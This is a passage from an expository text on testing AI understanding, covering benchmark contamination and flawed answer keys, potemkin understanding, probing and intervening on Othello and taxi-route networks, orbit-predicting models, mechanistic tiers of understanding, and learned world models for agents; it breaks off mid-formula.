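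Suppose LOOK-UP, the table of measured drops, scores 83% on a 100-question test because it has no entry for 17 of the times. If its owner filled the table by copying the answer key, the score reflects only how much of the key he copied. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it can happen by accident when a language model's training text includes the test.

A program can also use a *shortcut*, a cue that happens to go with the right answer. Suppose the test offers four distances for each time, and its author always wrote the correct distance to one decimal place and rounded the others to whole metres. A program that picked the distance with a decimal place would score 100% without using the time.

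*Goodhart's law* is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An engineer whose boss wants a higher score can drop a ball 17 more times, add the results to the table and raise LOOK-UP from 83% to 100%. She hasn't cheated, and every new entry is true, but the program is no better for any time that isn't in the test. The law can apply even if nobody aims at particular questions. If a company trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, part of that version's lead is probably luck. The host of Brain Inspired raised the problem with de Regt, who is helping to build a benchmark of scientific understanding.

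A test may also work on people for reasons that don't hold for machines, which was the problem with GPT-4's mark on the bar exam.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models could fix real software. Each of its 500 problems comes from one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and has to write a change that passes every hidden test. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older version and discard the bad ones.

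By early 2026 the best scores had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

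- In 35.5%, the hidden tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These faults make models look worse than they are, while contamination makes them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had such a parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. For some problems, all three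 could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's identification code.

If 82 of the 500 problems are nearly impossible to solve from the description alone, a capable programmer who had never seen them should score at most about 84%. A score above that would be better evidence of memory than of skill.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because the auditors chose problems that a model kept failing. They also didn't measure how many points contamination had added. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

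Flawed test questions can make a model look much less able than it is. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a check of 202 graduate-level physics questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. Graders had rejected the answers to 98 of them, and the checkers attributed 86 of those rejections to a faulty question or answer key and 8 to the model. Without those 86 questions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, rose from 47% to 79%. The corrected score is probably a little too high, because the checkers started from rejected answers and could easily miss a question where the model's answer matched a wrong answer key.

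### A benchmark for scientific understanding

Testers also need a way to choose their questions, which better marking would not provide. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) base the choice on the theory of de Regt, one of the four researchers. According to this theory, scientists understand a phenomenon by explaining it with a theory they can use. The researchers judge an agent's understanding of a phenomenon by how completely it represents the phenomenon, how well it explains it, and how many correct what-if inferences it can make, with a different kind of question for each. They mention a pendulum 5 metres long with a 2-kilogram weight, about which a tester might ask the following questions:

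| Kind of question | What the agent has to do | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Find the right information | What does the time of a small swing depend on? | The length and the strength of gravity |
| Why | Build an explanation | Why does this pendulum swing more slowly than a 1-metre one? | At the same distance from the centre, the longer string is closer to vertical, so gravity pulls the weight back less strongly |
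| What-if | Use the explanation on a changed case | How long would a full swing take on the Moon? | About 11 seconds, instead of 4.5 |

Some what-if questions change a quantity in the explanation, as the Moon question does. Others change something outside it, such as whether the string stays intact. An agent that kept calculating swings after the string broke would show that it didn't know where its explanation stopped applying.

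Barman and colleagues put what-if questions at the top because an agent that can answer them should also be able to answer why-questions, while the reverse doesn't hold. A student can memorise the explanation in the table without knowing how a pendulum would behave on the Moon. Woodward would presumably ask only what-if questions. Barman and colleagues reply that a tester who did so would give zero both to an agent that can explain pendulums but not answer what-if questions about them, and to one that has never heard of pendulums.

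They say that different questions should carry different weights, but they don't set any, and the choice of weights can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent A correctly answers 90% of the what-questions, 60% of the why-questions and 30% of the what-if questions, and agent B answers 60%, 60% and 50%. With equal weights, A scores 60% and B scores 57%. If why-questions count twice as much as what-questions, and what-if questions three times as much, A scores 50% and B scores 55%.

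The benchmark rests on an ability-based account. Teachers judge students by their answers without inspecting their brains, and Barman and colleagues argue that testers should treat machines the same way. All three levels consist of questions, whereas Thórisson's four tests also include making plans and re-creating the target. The benchmark needs experts in each field to write varied questions, keep the answers off the internet and agree on what is correct. Barman and colleagues would also include a few questions that nobody can yet answer, and mark the responses once scientists have found the answers, to test whether a machine has understood something new.

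The 2024 paper proposes the benchmark without running it. In November 2025, de Regt told Brain Inspired that the group was still building it, starting with physics, and had set up a website where people could submit questions and answers. He expected open questions to be the hardest part, because experts have to judge the answers. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) presents a separate set of 220 open-ended what-if questions for language models, covering science, technology, history and society. These questions are closer than the pendulum example to what people want to ask, but they are harder to mark.

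### Passing understanding on to a person

Mario Krenn and his co-authors suggest a different test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, based on whether a system can pass its understanding on to a human expert. It goes like this:

1. A teacher, which may be a person or a machine, explains a scientific theory and its main qualitative consequences to a human student.
2. A human referee questions the teacher and the student separately.
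3. If the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality, across various contexts and leaving out trivial ones, the teacher has scientific understanding.

Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher with a slow student would fail the test. Worse, a teacher who is wrong about everything would pass if the student believed it all, because both would give equally bad explanations. The result also depends heavily on who the referee is and which contexts count.

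One proposal would replace the referee with an exam. A student takes a test, works with the machine as a teacher, and then takes a second test with different questions on the same material. The rise in the student's score measures how well the machine passes understanding on. This is a clear improvement, but the machine's own understanding still has to be measured by a separate test, because a good textbook can also raise a student's physics score from 40% to 70% without understanding physics.

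An exam is a better test of a student than of a machine in one respect, because teachers have long experience of how students go wrong and know roughly which questions will reveal a lack of understanding.

### Potemkin understanding

Nobody can check a person's grasp of a concept on every possible case. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the middle line should have 7, will get nearly every haiku wrong in the same way.

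They treat a concept as a rule f that assigns 1 to every valid example or definition and 0 to every invalid one. The correct rule is f*, and F_h is the set of rules that people might hold. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of questions S for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, no person can get all the keystone questions right without having the right concept.

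Suppose each person holds one of three rules about haikus: 5-7-5, 5-8-5, or any three short lines. One 5-8-5 poem is enough to test them, because only someone with the correct rule will reject it. But suppose a machine might sort poems in any way at all. Ten poems then allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of verdicts. One correct answer rules out half of them and leaves 512, of which only one is entirely right.

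Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin understanding* for a machine that answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong rule, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to look prosperous. Exams designed for people are valid for machines if machines can misunderstand only in the ways people do, so potemkin understanding directly challenges the argument for treating machines like students.

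To find out whether potemkins occur, the researchers used definitions as keystones, assuming that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. They chose 32 concepts: 12 from literature (such as the haiku), 9 from game theory, and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They asked seven language models, all released by early 2025, to define each concept and then to say whether something was an example of it, produce an example that met extra conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

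The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives their error rates on the other tasks, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. The published error rates for classifying are twice those in the table, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing would give 100% instead of 50%.

| Model | Errors in classifying | Errors in producing | Errors in editing |
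|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Passing it made success on further questions only slightly more likely.

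Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether the models were at least self-consistent. Nine models, including two more from OpenAI, produced examples and non-examples of each concept and later classified their own output. Their answers were inconsistent in 11% of cases on average, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent as well as mistaken. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion well, but DeepSeek-R1 was inconsistent in only 2% of cases and still failed 39% of the production tasks, so incoherence can hardly explain most of its failures.

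A final, automated test began with questions that a model had answered correctly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The model wrote related questions, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions of them with a small deliberate error. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. On average, the grades were wrong 31% of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as 0.62 after the same doubling. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also overlook its own mistakes. But a grader can miss a small planted error through carelessness even if it understands the concept.

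The study's biggest gap is that nobody gave people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That is easy to believe for the rhyming poem, but harder for the task that asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a set number of outcomes in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Plenty of economics students could define that concept, *Pareto optimality*, and still get the table wrong.

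Some of the answer keys are also debatable. For the psychological biases, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1's error rate was 41% on these posts and only 9% on game theory, but the higher rate may partly reflect how hard it is to diagnose a stranger from one post.

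People who understand haikus still miscount syllables now and then. If such slips count as misunderstanding, even a keystone can't guarantee that a person has the right rule. If they don't count for people, they shouldn't count for machines, so a tester needs a way to tell a slip from a wrong idea. Repeated trials would help, since a slip should appear only occasionally while a wrong idea should keep causing the same errors.

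The scores come from models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the scores. A machine could still pass a human exam in a way that no human could, so anyone who relies on such an exam needs some evidence that this hasn't happened.

The argument is also compatible with behavioural testing. Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding a concept as giving the right verdict on every case, so a large enough lookup table would count as understanding it, just as Block's conversation machine would pass as a person. They object that testers ask too few questions of too few kinds.

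### What a finite test can show

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from what-if questions that nobody could have prepared for. Suppose a tester can set a pendulum's length to any of 1,000 values, gravity to any of 100, and the size of the swing to any of 100 between 0.1 and 10 degrees, which gives 10 million possible questions. Once the developer has finished the system, the tester picks 300 of them at random. A system that can answer only half the questions has practically no chance of getting all 300 right, and one that can answer 99% would do so about one time in 20. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the system can answer nearly all of the 10 million. If the program is also too small to store that many answers, it must be working them out.

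Testing the same concept in several ways, as Mancoridis and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence, because a memorised definition is little help in editing a poem. Giving people the same test would show which failures are specific to machines. Given the audits of 2026, researchers should also check the answer key before interpreting a failure.

But even a perfect score covers only the range the tester sampled. The textbook formula for how long a pendulum takes to swing ignores how wide the swing is. The formula is wrong by at most 0.2% for swings of up to 10 degrees, but at 90 degrees a real swing takes about 18% longer than the formula predicts. If all 300 questions are about swings of up to 10 degrees and the tester accepts answers within 1%, a program that uses the textbook formula and one that uses the exact theory will both get every question right.

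She could add wider swings to her tests, and the first program would fail. But no finite list of tests can include every condition, and hers would still leave some out, such as a string that stretches or air thick enough to slow the weight. She would have to look at the formula inside the program to find out beforehand which of those conditions it allows for.

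## Testing for understanding by examining a system's internals

Anyone who opens EQUATION can read its formula, but a trained neural network contains no such readable formula. It has millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody chose by hand, and it passes each input through a series of *layers*, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. Researchers can record every number that a layer produces, but it is hard to find out what the numbers stand for and whether the network uses them.

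### Training a probe on the Othello network

A *probe* is a small model trained to read one piece of information from a larger network's internal activity. Probes were already a standard tool when *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used them to look for a world model in a network that had learned the board game Othello. Many later studies follow its method.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of the moves therefore shows which squares are full, but someone has to work through the game to find each disc's colour.

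The network, Othello-GPT, was a small language model whose only "words" were the 60 squares that players can move to. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves, and nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four opening moves and retrained the network without any games that began with it. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

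They then trained the probes roughly as follows.

1. They fed the finished network many games and recorded 512 numbers from a chosen layer after each move.
2. They used the rules to work out the true board at that point, and labelled each square black, white or empty.
3. They trained a probe on four-fifths of these records to predict the labels from the 512 numbers.
4. They tested the probe on the remaining fifth.
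5. They did the same with an untrained network, for comparison.

The simplest kind of probe is *linear*. For each square, it calculates three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one each for black, white and empty, and picks the state with the largest sum. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the roughly 27% they misclassified when applied to an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, misclassified only 1.7%. On the untrained network it did hardly better than the linear probe, so training had evidently added something that the complex probe could detect.

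### Changing the internal activity

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. Suppose an engineer adds a line to LOOK-UP that calculates ½gt² and does nothing with the result. A probe could read that result from the program's memory with perfect accuracy, but deleting the line wouldn't change any of the program's answers. A probe may also compute some of the information itself. Othello-GPT receives the full list of moves, which is enough to work out the board, so a powerful enough probe might learn to work out the board from any network that preserved the list.

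Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity to see whether its predictions changed too. For example, they took a position with a white disc on a certain square and adjusted the 512 numbers until the probe read that disc as black. If the network uses the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The next layer partly reversed the change, so they repeated it in several layers.

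They counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of top predictions from the network, and scored each illegal move included and each legal move left out as a mistake. If eight moves are legal and the network's top eight include one illegal move, they also leave out a legal one, which makes two mistakes. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 mistakes without the change and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for boards that never occur, so this is good evidence that it computes its moves from something like a board.

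### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed partly because of what they were trained to identify. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate.

To see why this made such a difference, imagine that one number in the network is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turn, +1 means a black disc, but on White's turn it means a white one. A probe that treated +1 as "black" would be right about half the time, even though the number contains the information the network needs. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong thing.

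Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's internal board more simply, by adding the "mine" or "yours" pattern to the network's activity. This cut the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found a pattern for the discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it changed the predictions, though less cleanly. This result matters because a model of Othello should represent what a move does to the discs as well as where the discs are.

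However, the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often reached the right legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses a simpler method late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Yet changing the internal board still changed its predictions in those positions, so it seems to use the board as well.

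Researchers have since applied probes and interventions to networks that play chess, solve mazes and track where things are in a text. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the Othello experiments to several other language models.

### The taxi model and its impossible map

A network can make legal moves without much of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

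They tried a stricter test on networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route in the training data began with a starting point and a destination, followed by moves such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from routes that wandered at random. All three almost always chose a legal next move.

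Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same routes open to them, however they got there. So Vafa and colleagues took pairs of routes that met in this way and checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after both. They call the result the *compression* score, which would be 1 for a perfect map. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with the legal move it had ranked lowest.

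| Training routes | Accuracy of a probe for the current intersection | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 75% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 51% |

With detours at one move in ten, the network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route only 6% of the time, even though all three networks would have seemed to have a good map based on the probes alone.

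Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the third network's routes implied. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labeled "northwest" that ran east and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few errors would ruin any map drawn this way, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

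They also applied the compression test to Othello. The network trained on random games did well. A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, did poorly. When two openings led to the same board, it usually failed to treat them alike. The strong results for Othello-GPT may therefore depend on its training data, since random games reach far more kinds of position than real ones do.

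### A good map and a lost taxi

Vafa and colleagues drew their map from the network's outputs. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map there. Each intersection had its own pattern of activity. Probes that used these patterns identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

To test whether the network used the patterns, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. When it was one move from its destination, they subtracted the pattern for its current intersection and added the pattern for another intersection, from which a different move led to the same destination. The network made the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 such cases. It never made that move without the change, and made it only 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections.

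They also tested for streets. They added an intersection's pattern, gave the network a move, and checked which pattern grew most in response. For 77% of the streets, it was the pattern for the intersection at the other end. This is closer to what a model-based account requires than a probe that reads only the taxi's position, because it shows that the network represents how one position leads to another.

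The wrong turns seem to happen mostly because the network misidentifies the intersection it has reached. It represents 4,516 intersections as patterns in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap, an arrangement known as *superposition*. On average, a pattern is about 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. If the true intersection's pattern has strength 10, the neighbour's therefore registers at 10 × cos 48°, or about 6.7. The network then picks the neighbour only if stray activity adds over 3.3 more to it than to the true pattern. If the true pattern's strength drops to 5, a difference of about 1.7 is enough.

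The signal gets weaker on long trips when the destination is still far away. Training routes typically began 9 moves from the destination, and test routes 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The last two scores are still well short of perfect, so strengthening the pattern is at best a partial fix.

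The network has a separate mechanism for direction, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, the taxi kept to real streets but seldom reached distant destinations, so a good map alone was not enough to navigate well.

In the other two networks, they could identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, so Vafa and colleagues' verdict looks right for those networks. Vafa and colleagues' own probes scored 91% and 92% on them, but those figures are averages over moments in rides, so they can't be compared directly with the share of intersections that pass a threshold.

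The network could send a passenger the wrong way because its map is wrong or because it loses its place on an accurate map. The difference matters to an engineer, who might be able to fix the second problem by training the network on longer trips. Tests of the outputs alone had not shown which problem it had.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

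They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each in the form of a list of positions at regular intervals. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error at all. They then trained it a little further on a new task, which was to give the force on each planet. According to Newton,

F = Gm₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need few examples to learn the new task. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

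The researchers trained the network further on 10,000 solar systems, then looked for the law behind its predictions using a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of another learning program, which had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

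This comparison may be a little unfair to the network. A planet's own mass has hardly any effect on its orbit. If the Earth took Jupiter's place and moved at Jupiter's speed, it would follow nearly the same path, but the Sun would pull on it with about 1/300 of the force. A list of positions may therefore contain too little information to work out the force, while the other program received the masses. But this doesn't easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance.

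Vafa and colleagues used a similar method on Othello. They gave random labels, 0 or 1, to a small number of board positions and trained networks to predict the labels from the moves. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On this test, where 1 is a perfect score, a transformer (the design behind most language models) scored 0.70 after learning to predict Othello moves and 0.71 without that training. Other designs did improve with that training, and the networks that scored better also tended to do better on more natural tasks, such as working out which player had more discs.

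Vafa and colleagues think the networks often group together positions that have the same legal moves. When they trained some networks to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same exits tend to have similar patterns. But they also found a map in the network, and they argue that the grouping protects it, because if the network confuses two intersections with the same exits, its next move will still be legal.

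The five laws of force, like the impossible street map, come from a network's outputs. A probe might conceivably find something closer to Newton's law inside the orbit network, as one found a good map inside the taxi network. Even if it did, the network couldn't use it for a closely related task. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 research by Lepori and others, who found that language models can form a representation from the text they are given and then fail to use it when a task requires it.

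### Three tiers of understanding

Each of these networks learned one small world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also uses findings about larger models, and sorts the findings into three tiers by the kind of connection the network has learned.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It reached full strength only when the bridge was present, so it didn't just stand for bridges in general. When the researchers held this activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

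Researchers call such a pattern a *feature*. They found this one with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to represent the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still debate whether this method finds the features a model actually uses. Turning a feature up to ten times its maximum is also a crude test. It shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but the model never reaches that state on its own. Removing the feature during ordinary conversations about bridges would better test its normal role.

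*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts. In a simplified picture, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activates the feature for "in San Francisco" through a strong weight between them. Studies that intervene on language models have found that the models retrieve many facts in roughly this way, mostly in a particular kind of layer. These facts are static, but a network can also track a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does when it updates its internal representation of the board after each move.

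*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that connects them. A good example is the small network that went from memorising clock arithmetic to calculating it. Nanda and other researchers worked out from the network's weights how it does the calculation. On a 12-hour clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the rule

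cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and a similar rule for the sine. For 9 + 5, this gives the sine and cosine of 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The answer 2, at 60 degrees, scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The real network used a "clock" with 113 numbers, on which neighbouring answers score almost the same. To separate them, it used several circles, with the numbers going round each at a different speed, and added up the scores. The researchers confirmed the procedure partly by deleting pieces of the network's activity and measuring how much worse it performed. Such switches from memorising to calculating typically make a network less complex by measures such as minimum description length, which Wilkenfeld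 uses in his account of understanding.

In these terms, LOOK-UP has a list of static facts and EQUATION has a principle. Many philosophers would hesitate to credit a language model with understanding just because it links Marie Curie to "physicist". Beckmann and Queloz can reply that such a link is only their middle tier. But then most of the dispute about understanding concerns the third tier, and the clearest example there is a small network that did only clock arithmetic.

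### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models do ordinary arithmetic less tidily. Vafa and colleagues cite 2024 research by Nikankin and others, who found that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single general procedure. Each heuristic responds to some pattern in the numbers, such as one of them falling in a certain range, and makes answers consistent with that pattern more likely.

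For example, suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One heuristic might favour answers from 80 to 88 when the first number is from 45 to 49 and the second is from 35 to 39. Another might favour answers that end in 5 when the last digits are 7 and 8. Only 85 fits both, so the model gets the right answer even though no part of it has added 47 and 38.

A set of such rules can cover far more sums than a table of the same size, because each rule helps with many sums. The rule about last digits is itself a small piece of clock arithmetic, on a clock with ten numbers, so heuristics and principles differ in degree. But there is no reason to expect a model with heuristics for two-digit numbers to get five-digit numbers right, and it may fail on particular pairs of numbers that its rules miss.

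Beckmann and Queloz accept that a language model uses heuristics alongside more principled mechanisms. They conclude that people should ask which mechanism is doing a given task, not whether the whole model understands. Asking this could help explain potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. If one mechanism produces the definition and another judges the examples, altering the first would change the definitions but not the judgements. If a single feature guided both, altering it should change both.

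### Which findings would show a model that guides behaviour

Finding the right information in a model with a probe is some evidence of understanding. The evidence is much stronger if changing that information changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, especially if random changes of the same size have little effect. But a model that relies on a bag of heuristics could pass this test too. For example, a model with no general rule for adding would presumably still change its answer to 47 + 38 if a researcher changed the activity that represents the last digits.

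To count as a model, the representation must also include the relations between what it represents. For the taxi network, this meant testing the streets as well as the intersections. For a network that predicts how far objects fall, a researcher might look for separate patterns for the time and the strength of gravity. She could then raise the one for gravity by a tenth and check whether the predicted distance also rose by a tenth for both short and long falls. A network with a separate heuristic for each range of times would probably respond in only some ranges.

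She would also want the system to use the same pattern on a different task, such as predicting the ball's speed when it lands. Changing the board represented inside Othello-GPT changes the moves it predicts, but when Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the same kind of games, its representation of the board didn't help it with new tasks. Under a model-based account, such a network could count as having a model that guides its moves, but an engineer who hoped to use the network for anything else would have little reason to value that model.

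Finally, the researcher would need to measure how much of the network's behaviour its internal model explains. The taxi network has an accurate map and uses it, but it still loses track of its location on long trips. Late in a game, the Othello network may predict moves before it has computed the state of the board.

Researchers who can examine a network's internals can look for all of this directly, which the theorems about recovering a world model from an agent's choices don't allow. But in almost every case with strong evidence so far, the researchers could calculate the true state of the network's world and knew what to look for. Even then, the first Othello study looked for black and white pieces, while the network represented them as "mine" and "yours". For a language model that answers medical questions, nobody has a complete list of the states and relations a good world model would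 contain.

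## Whether aiming at understanding produces better systems

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Cyc, a program meant to understand everyday life using knowledge that people wrote into it. His team entered facts and rules in a logical language, for example, that parents love their children and that people are happy when someone they love succeeds. Cyc could then match a search for pictures of happy people to a photograph of a man watching his daughter learn to walk, even if the caption didn't mention happiness. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of these facts and rules. It had some commercial uses, but it never learned to read well enough to replace the people entering its knowledge, as Lenat had hoped it would.

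In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into a program usually helps at first, but that search and learning eventually do better because they can exploit ever more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how strong players think.

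Sutton's lesson counts against writing a model by hand, as someone did for EQUATION, but not against a program that learns its own model. In 1991 Sutton himself had published Dyna, a design for an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to practise.

### Practising inside a learned model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how DreamerV3, a modern agent of this kind, learns a video game or a robot task.

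1. **Encode.** A network compresses each image x into a short code z.
2. **Predict.** The agent updates a memory h from what it remembered, saw and did a moment ago, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where a is the action. It then predicts the next code from h_t, before it gets the next image, along with the reward. Training reduces the difference between the predicted code and the real one.
3. **Imagine.** Starting from a real moment, a network called the *actor* chooses an action, the model predicts the result, the actor chooses again, and so on for 16 steps. Another network, the *critic*, estimates how much reward would come after that.
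4. **Improve.** The actor becomes more likely to choose actions that led to more reward in imagination. The agent meanwhile goes on playing the real game, which gives the model new data.

If the code were the same for every image, it would be perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this, the model also has to reconstruct the image from the code. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% of its value and one 1,000 steps away for about 5%.

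When DreamerV3 acts in the actual environment, it uses its world model to keep track of the current state, and the actor picks an action immediately, without looking ahead.

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, does look ahead. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict a representation of the missing parts rather than the pixels themselves. They argue that predicting pixels wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the approach as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

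Video alone doesn't show what a robot's own movements would do. Assran and colleagues therefore trained a second network on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, to predict how each movement would change the representation. To move an object, the robot gets a picture of the result that someone wants. It imagines many random sequences of movements and scores each one by

E = ‖P(actions) − z_goal‖₁

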